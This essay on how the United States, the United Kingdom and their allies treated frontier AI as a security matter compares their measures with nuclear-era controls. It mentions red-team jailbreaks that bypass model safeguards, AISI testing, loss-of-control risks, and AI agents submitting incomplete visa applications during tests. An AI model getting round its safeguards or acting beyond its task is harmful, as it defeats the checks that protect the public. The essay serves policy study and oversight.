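# How the UK, the EU and other US allies treated frontier AI as a security matter, 2020–2026

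## What securitization means and what a nuclear-style posture consists of

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write software, look for weaknesses in a computer network, summarise intelligence reports and help a student with chemistry, so it doesn't fit neatly into the categories governments use to divide their work. Between 2020 and 2026, US allies had to decide whether to treat such models as a danger to national security, a product to regulate or an industry to build, and they answered differently. Britain set up a state institute to test models for serious dangers. The European Union passed a law that regulates AI as a product and exempts exclusively military uses. France backed a national industry with the armed forces as a customer, and Japan put promoting AI ahead of controlling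 it.

Companies outside these countries owned most of the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. China has the other large group of developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. France has Mistral AI, which trains its own models. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in London, but Google's American parent company, Alphabet, owns it.

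### How an issue becomes a security matter

In political science, securitization means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival. The idea comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* in 1998. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional view that security concerns survival, but studied how people come to treat an issue as a matter of life and death instead of studying the dangers themselves. They looked for this process in five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

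Securitization starts with a speaker, usually someone in authority, who claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, which theorists call the "referent object", may be a state, an economy, a way of life or the whole of humanity. The speaker asks an audience to accept the claim and allow an exceptional measure that it would refuse in ordinary times. Suppose a minister tells parliament that the next AI model will let a terrorist group build a biological weapon, and asks for the power to seize any such model without a court order. The minister is the speaker, the population is the referent object, parliament is the audience, and seizure without a court order is the exceptional measure. If parliament doesn't accept the claim, the minister has made what theorists call a "securitizing move", but securitization has not occurred because it requires the audience's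 acceptance.

Buzan and Wæver later defined securitization as a successful "speech act", in a passage quoted by Stritzel (2007). A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as betting, promising or naming a ship. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction from E-International Relations, repeats these examples from the 1998 book. Buzan and his co-authors also placed public issues on a scale. At one end, the state takes no interest in an issue. In the middle, the issue is political, a subject of laws, budgets and argument, and even a very strict AI law can belong here. At the far end, the issue has become a matter of security, and people accept action outside the normal rules.

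*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitization shows only that people have been persuaded of a danger, not that the danger is real. It also warns that governments may use securitization to justify authoritarian measures.

But persuasion alone is a weak test for comparing governments. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd objects that scholars have been setting the standard of success themselves. Under her stricter standard, a securitization succeeds only if the claim about a threat changes the behaviour of the speaker or of someone acting on the speaker's instructions.

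Floyd's test distinguishes between pieces of evidence that commentators tend to treat alike. RUSI lists several signs that governments are securitizing frontier AI, including the habit of calling models "capabilities", the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, and a US export-control directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The name change alone doesn't require developers to do anything, whereas the directive immediately led Anthropic to suspend access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying.

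A government can also take a far-reaching measure and defend it as consumer protection or industrial policy, while barely mentioning survival. Anyone comparing countries therefore has to examine speeches and measures separately, then check whether officials used the speeches to justify the measures.

### What American officials and experts said

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, studied the speeches systematically but covered only the United States. They collected twenty-five "speech acts" about AI, using the term broadly to include executive orders, official reports, expert statements, essays and press articles. The texts came from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using a text-analysis program, they marked passages with thirty codes such as "risk", "adversary"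 and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for two ways of speaking, which they call grammars. In the threat grammar, a speaker names an enemy, presses for urgent action and justifies secrecy or unconstrained power. In the risk grammar, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy in view, and asks for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which officials trade AI off against other goods. Two of the twenty-five texts showed neither grammar. One of these was a September 2024 State Department statement that mentioned neither an enemy nor anything in need of protection.

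Across the whole collection, "security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. The code for regulation coincided with the code for risk 66 times, but with the code for threat only 7 times. The clearest contrast is between President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the President and Congress. Regulation made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while militarization made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. The report also contained 696 references to China.

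The paper attributes the difference between threat and risk language mainly to institutions. Defence and security bodies speak of threats, in line with their mission, while civil departments speak of risks they can manage. The paper also considers a partisan explanation, since the threat language came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk language from Joe Biden's term, but leaves it open because there were too few texts to test it.

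The scientists and technical experts mostly described AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, which theorists call macrosecuritization. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, focused instead on national security, with the United States facing a threat from China on behalf of the free world. Both outlooks can support the same measure. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a government that makes its AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft also keeps those models from terrorists. But a government that cares most about winning a race will find it harder to agree on limits with its rivals.

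The percentages need some care because a code such as "militarization" picks up a text's subject as well as its tone. The highest share in the article, 43.7%, belongs to a Congressional Research Service report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which would discuss armed forces even if its author had no wish to alarm anyone. The article also reports no check on whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. These problems probably affect the finding about institutions less than the exact figures, and that finding matters for comparing allies. A British defence paper and a French economics ministry's plan may sound different because of who wrote them, even if the two governments agree.

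Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest how far regulation could go within ordinary politics. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. This seems normal to them, since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries face similar requirements. But they think securitization would probably have to come before a regime in which the state registered, monitored and controlled every model above some level of capability.

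### Six components from the Atomic Energy Acts

States have run a regime that severe before, for nuclear technology, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite two earlier comparisons with AI. In 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan predicted that governments would consider extraordinary measures for AI like those of the early nuclear decades. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress launch an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

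Such comparisons are vague unless they specify how the United States treated nuclear technology. Two acts of the U.S. Congress show this fairly exactly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the whole field under a new civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* rewrote the first law and let private companies into nuclear power. The two acts share six components, and a state that combines them can be said to have a nuclear-style posture.

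**Ownership or licensing.** In 1946 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of fissionable material and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who held plutonium when the Act passed lost title to it and received compensation. Congress required a licence for equipment that used such material. The looser 1954 rules let a company own a power reactor under a licence of up to forty years, but the United States still owned the nuclear fuel inside it.

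State ownership was fairly easy to establish in 1946 because the Manhattan Project had already built the plants and weapons at public expense, and the President only had to transfer them to the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies built frontier AI, so state ownership would require nationalisation. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that a government considers the danger small.

**Secrecy.** Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, whereas other information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted data was later described as "born secret", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On that reading, a chemist who worked out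 a new way to enrich uranium would have held restricted data before any official had heard of it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress was carrying the Manhattan Project's rigid controls over into peacetime.

**Vetting.** An engineer at a company with a US Atomic Energy Commission contract could not see restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated the engineer's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had judged the access safe. The company had to agree to these conditions in writing before it could get the contract or a licence. From 1954 the Civil Service Commission did most of the investigations, while the FBI continued to handle doubtful cases and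 the most sensitive posts.

**Denial.** Congress barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. It also forbade the Commission to distribute fissionable material to any foreign government. The law made no general exception for allies, and Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost the cooperation it had counted on.

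In 1954 Congress replaced its ban on supplying nuclear material to foreign governments with conditions. A government could receive material for civil use if it signed an agreement and guaranteed that it would not use the material for military purposes or pass it on without permission. The President had to find in writing that the agreement carried no unreasonable risk, and the agreement then had to be before a congressional committee for thirty days. Congress also barred companies under foreign ownership or control from getting reactor licences. A similar British rule for frontier AI would prevent Google DeepMind from getting a licence, because its parent company is American.

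**Inspection.** Some laboratories could make small quantities of fissionable material for research in their own equipment. The Commission had to inspect that work frequently and take material back from any user who ignored its safety standards, which could halt the work. It could also revoke licences for the use of atomic energy. By 1954 it had an Inspection Division, and if Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences and send people into a plant to recover the material.

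**A state programme for military use.** The Commission itself did weapons research and produced atomic bombs, for which it needed the President's express consent at least once a year. It was a crime for anyone else to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority.

None of these rules applies to AI exactly as written. The table gives one interpretation of each for frontier models, along with a milder arrangement that would not meet it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

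| Component | What would count for frontier AI | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or licensing | The state owns the model, or nobody may train one without a licence | Developers notify a regulator |
| Secrecy | The law makes designs and weights secret from the start | A company protects them as trade secrets |
| Vetting | The state investigates laboratory staff before they see the weights | A company runs its own background checks |
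| Denial | A law or order bars foreigners, allies included, from the model | A company chooses not to sell in some country |
| Inspection | Officials may examine or test a model and order work to stop | A developer invites officials to test a model before release |
| State programme | The state directs the building of frontier models for military use | The armed forces buy a commercial model |

Many of the entries in the right-hand column are things that companies do voluntarily. These measures can matter a great deal in practice, and a developer may find a government's request hard to refuse. But a company can withdraw what it offers, which nobody could do under the nuclear controls of 1946.

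### Weapons control and civil safety regulation

People who say that AI needs rules like those for nuclear technology may mean either the regime that keeps bombs, and the knowledge of how to make them, in the hands of the state, or the one that keeps reactors from harming people who live nearby. The 1954 Act covers both, in chapters that read very differently.

Chapter 9 covered weapons. The Commission could make them without giving public notice, but it needed the President's consent every year, and nobody else could have them. Chapter 10 covered licences for civil facilities. An applicant for a commercial licence had to show that the plant would serve a useful purpose, agree to observe safety standards "to protect health and to minimize danger to life or property", and hand over technical information. Before licensing a commercial power plant, the Commission had to publish notice of the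 application in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, once a week for four weeks, and then wait four more weeks. The general statute on administrative procedure also applied to licensing, with special arrangements to protect secret data.

Congress has kept this division, with military application and civil licences in separate subchapters of the US Code, and was still amending the 1954 Act in July 2024. In the mid-1970s two new bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over the work of the Atomic Energy Commission. Since then, different officials have licensed power reactors and built warheads. A note to the code, reprinted by CustomsMobile, covers the old commission's abolition and the transfer of its functions, and an NRC statute collection lists the executive order that activated its successors.

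Weapons control and civil safety regulation differ in much the way the threat grammar and the risk grammar do. Weapons control relies on secrecy and refusal because it assumes an adversary who wants the technology. Civil safety regulation assumes an operator who may be careless or unlucky, so it relies on standards, records and inspectors, and much of it happens in public. Both regimes use licensing and inspection, so a country that licenses or inspects AI developers does not necessarily resemble one more than the other. Secrecy from the moment of creation, denial to allies and a state weapons programme are better signs of weapons control.

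Civil and military nuclear work were never fully separate, even in 1954. A civil licensee had to accept vetting before its staff could see restricted data, and the Commission had to refuse a licence that would harm "the common defense and security", even if the reactor was safe. These rules were needed because a reactor uses, and can produce, material that also goes into bombs. Frontier AI is even harder to separate into civil and military uses, because the same model may both check a bank's software for weaknesses and find a way to break into the bank's systems.

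Still, a country can resemble one regime without resembling the other. A government might make developers document and test their models under published rules, fine them for breaches and let them appeal to a court. It would look much like a civil nuclear regulator but share almost nothing with the weapons side of the 1946 Act. Another government might run a secret laboratory for military models and leave commercial developers alone. A single scale from lax to strict could give both governments the same score.

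## What the United States did, as the measure for its allies

Most companies that build frontier AI are American, so the US government could control them more directly than any ally could. From 2023 to 2026, it relied on mild standing arrangements and one severe order, which lasted eighteen days.

### Reporting and testing under two presidents

The first step was a reporting duty in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers on their training, security measures and test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president call on private industry for national defence. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a provisional threshold above the public estimates for any model then on the market.

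In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make such reporting regular. According to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, the rule would have required developers and cloud providers to report on security and red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told TechTarget that collecting such data was within BIS's mandate. He was less persuaded by the argument about foreign adversaries, because they can also use models that American companies didn't make.

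Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finalised the rule. The reporting duty had lasted just under fifteen months. Developers had to file reports, but they could train whatever they liked without a licence.

In January 2025, the Biden administration also issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

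The US AI Safety Institute, a small testing centre that Biden's administration set up inside the Commerce Department in late 2023, survived the change of president. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and RUSI notes that its mandate turned towards national security. By 30 November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). The latest name follows Trump's instruction to federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

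The centre has had no power to demand a model under any of these names. Developers let it test their models by agreement, so its work does not meet the nuclear laws' definition of inspection.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such designations are made under procurement law, usually to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. But in this case the government acted because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

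Anthropic and the government fought over the designation in federal courts in Washington and California. RUSI reports that Trump, after meeting company heads at the G7 summit in June, said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. But both cases were still open later that month.

Such a designation restricts what the government and its contractors may buy, but it doesn't stop the company from training a model or selling it to anyone else. The Pentagon used it to punish a company for holding its technology back, which reverses the reasoning of 1946, when Congress kept atomic technology out of private hands because it was dangerous.

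American agencies were already using frontier models for military work. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm writes that the National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, and that the government used it to find and patch weaknesses in its own systems. He adds that frontier models helped rank targets in the American air campaign against Iran, through a Pentagon system called Project Maven. These details need some caution because they come from a blog essay about mostly secret activity. If Grimm is right about the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic, a company it had blacklisted.

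All of this comes closest to the sixth component, a state programme for military use, but falls short because the armed forces were customers for models that private companies had designed, trained and sold to the public or to selected partners.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's main standing measure on frontier models was an executive order, which he signed on 2 June after it had been shelved. The White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed text was almost the same as a leaked draft that Politico had published on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. One difference that mattered a good deal to developers was how long the government could have a new model before other outside partners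 received it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure was 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several departments to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its new model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The departments had 60 days to set this up.

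The order also deals with defence against hackers. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share newly found software flaws and agree which to fix first. Homeland Security was to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order binds federal agencies, but developers can decline. Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. He also explicitly refused the licensing component, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

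The preview resembles an inspection, but the government has no legal power to compel it. The government classifies the threshold but not the models, which makes this different from secrecy under the Atomic Energy Acts. The order also requires the government to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, and questions how voluntary the preview is. A company that the Pentagon has just named a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a request from the same government. That seems a fair point about Anthropic, but there was less evidence of pressure on other developers on 2 June than by the end of the month.

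### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

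Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and published the directive's terms the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

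The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, formally imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, and Commerce counted a foreigner's remote use as one of these, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered only foreigners' access, so Anthropic needed no permission to train the models, or to serve Americans if it could have identified them.

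Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters had seen a copy of the letter. Anonymous sources also said a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

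Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic was assessing its own product in a dispute it badly wanted to win, but if the tests are sound, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The government may have worried about what a better jailbreak would make possible, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model.

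Lutnick cited two powers as the legal basis for the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce often sends private letters of this general type, called "is-informed" letters. They usually go to exporters of chips or chip-making equipment and concern particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security, but the letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners worldwide.

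Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that much of the reasoning was new:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website.
- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.
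- The rule on military intelligence names specific countries, China and Russia among them, but the licence requirement would have applied equally to a Canadian.

The firm did accept that what was publicly known about the models' abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called the use of export law unprecedented and its legality open to question.

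The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

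Lutnick attached terms (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The company had also trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own account, stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to important new models, technical staff to work beside official evaluators, and computing capacity for their research.

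CAISI tested the old and new safeguards while Fable 5 was off the market. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as then writing that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". For those two and a half weeks, officials had something very like inspection. They examined a model, and its developer couldn't sell it abroad until they were satisfied. But their power came from export law, and Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans throughout if it had been able to sort its users by nationality.

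**The legal challenge.** Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic didn't join the case. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it had asked the court for, and the court appears not to have ruled on the department's theory.

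In late June, after a request from the government but no order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. The Anthropic episode was still going on, so the request must have been hard to refuse.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump returned to voluntary methods, signing the White House Accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

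Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its charter calls for it to review how companies report breaches and to recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to report, until early February 2027.

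On 9 October the Force went further, announcing that developers must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the report of the statement mentioned no penalties or means of checking compliance.

In the rather mundane incident then in the news, Anthropic's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was still only considering mandatory reporting. So the duty it had announced eight days earlier was probably a demand not backed by any rule.

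The Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and officials gain no right to enter the laboratories.

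### The record against the six components

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Defense Production Act | Developers above a threshold | October 2023 to January 2025 | Licensing, not met |
| AI diffusion rule | Export-control law | Nobody in practice | January to May 2025, when Commerce announced its end | Denial, never enforced |
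| CAISI's testing | Agreements with developers | No developer against its will | Continuing under new names | Inspection, not met |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Procurement law | Government buyers and contractors | From February 2026, in court in June | State programme, not met |
| Order of 2 June | President's general authority | Federal agencies | From June 2026, with no end date | Inspection, not met |
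| Directive of 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anthropic | Eighteen days | Denial, met |
| White House Accord | None | Nobody in law | From September 2026 | Inspection, not met |
| Incident-reporting statement | None given | Developers, without stated penalties | From October 2026 | Licensing, not met |

Only the directive of 12 June clearly meets one of the six components, denial. It barred foreigners by order and made no exception for allies, as Congress had done with nuclear information in 1946. According to press reports, the administration also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, and dropped the request in October. This does not count as denial here because it was a request rather than an order.

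The United States did not adopt the rest of the nuclear model. The state owned no frontier developer, and nobody needed a licence to train a model. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials favoured buying stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would be far from the exclusive ownership that Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission. No law made model weights secret from the start, and the government didn't vet laboratory staff. The directive decided access by nationality, so a Canadian engineer with a spotless record lost access to a model that an American colleague could have kept using without any investigation.

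Even the one measure that qualifies may deserve little weight, since officials improvised it and reversed it within three weeks. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the outcome "good news" but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have improvised because, without broader safety rules for AI, it had no tool except one-off private letters. The administration also did not try to build public support for exceptional powers. Trump spent the year promising not to burden the industry, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Lutnick made his case about foreign spies in a letter that the government never published. The measure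 hardly counts as securitization under the original theory, which requires an audience to accept the claim. It fits Floyd's test better, because officials described a threat and then acted on it.

The objection is strong on legal grounds. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after open debate and the controls lasted for years, whereas the directive applied to one company and no court is known to have upheld it. The objection is weaker as an account of what the government can do. Lutnick needed only a letter to make a leading American model unavailable worldwide on a Friday evening, and his department has kept the option of doing so again. Anthropic changed its safeguards and release procedures as a result.

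A fair comparison with the allies therefore has to separate the most drastic step each government took from the powers it holds permanently. The United States took a very drastic step but had little permanent authority, so an ally with a modest but permanent statute could already have gone further on permanent powers.

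## The United Kingdom's case for treating frontier AI as a security matter

Lutnick could take a leading model off the market because the company that made it was American, but no British minister could have done that to Anthropic or OpenAI. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, describes Britain as home to no major AI developer, and Google DeepMind is American-owned. British ministers argued that a government can protect its people from a technology made elsewhere if it employs scientists who can test it. They founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) on that argument in 2023, and from 2025 they increasingly described its work as national security.

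### Why test models made elsewhere

The UK government set out most of its case in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023). A country faces the dangers of frontier AI even if it has no frontier AI industry, since a criminal in Leeds can use a model trained in California. Developers tested their own models, but they followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. The government also argued that only governments can run some tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an examiner has to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for one would work, and most people who know that work for states.

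Testing a model is also much cheaper than building one, because it takes scientists, computers and access to the model but not the huge sums that developers spend on training. AISI costs about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre is right. In return, ministers learn what a new model can do, and a developer may hear of a flaw in time to fix it before release. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who later renamed AISI, also saw a political benefit, saying that only countries that understand the technology deeply will be able to build what they need from it.

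AISI's results give the argument some support. By December 2025 its testers had spent two years trying to get round the safeguards of models from several companies. They could still bypass every system, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold and says protection still varied across companies. A government that relied on each developer's own account would have struggled to make that comparison.

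But testing a model doesn't give a government any control over it. The government admitted in 2023 that tests might miss the limits of a model's abilities. It also decided that AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. And AISI needs the developers' consent, which it partly lost in September 2026 and recovered in October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told reporters that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how long any arrangement will last.

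### From Bletchley to Munich

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the institute around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, which it hosted in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. AISI replaced a smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The phrase "Sputnik moment" originally referred to American alarm at a Soviet satellite, but Donelan applied it to all of humanity and mentioned no rival, which puts her closer to the risk grammar than to the threat grammar.

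The first remit was wide. AISI was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and the government stated outright that both safety and security were in scope. It listed four subjects for early tests:

- abilities that help people do harm, such as hacking or chemistry;
- effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, where people can no longer restrain what a system does.

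As part of monitoring loss-of-control risks, the government also wanted to track whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. Three years later, a prime minister made that possibility his main warning.

The meanings of "safety" and "security" were unsettled from the start. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) describes how British officials merged AI policy with cybersecurity after ChatGPT appeared. According to Muller, some prioritised safety, meaning guarding against misuse, and others prioritised security, meaning defending systems against new threats. Kyle later put misuse at the centre of "security", so a change from one word to the other is poor evidence that the work itself changed.

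The UK also used security language before the renaming. At a NATO cyber defence conference in London in 2024, the Labour government announced a laboratory for AI security research. According to Defence Online, the laboratory would work first with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

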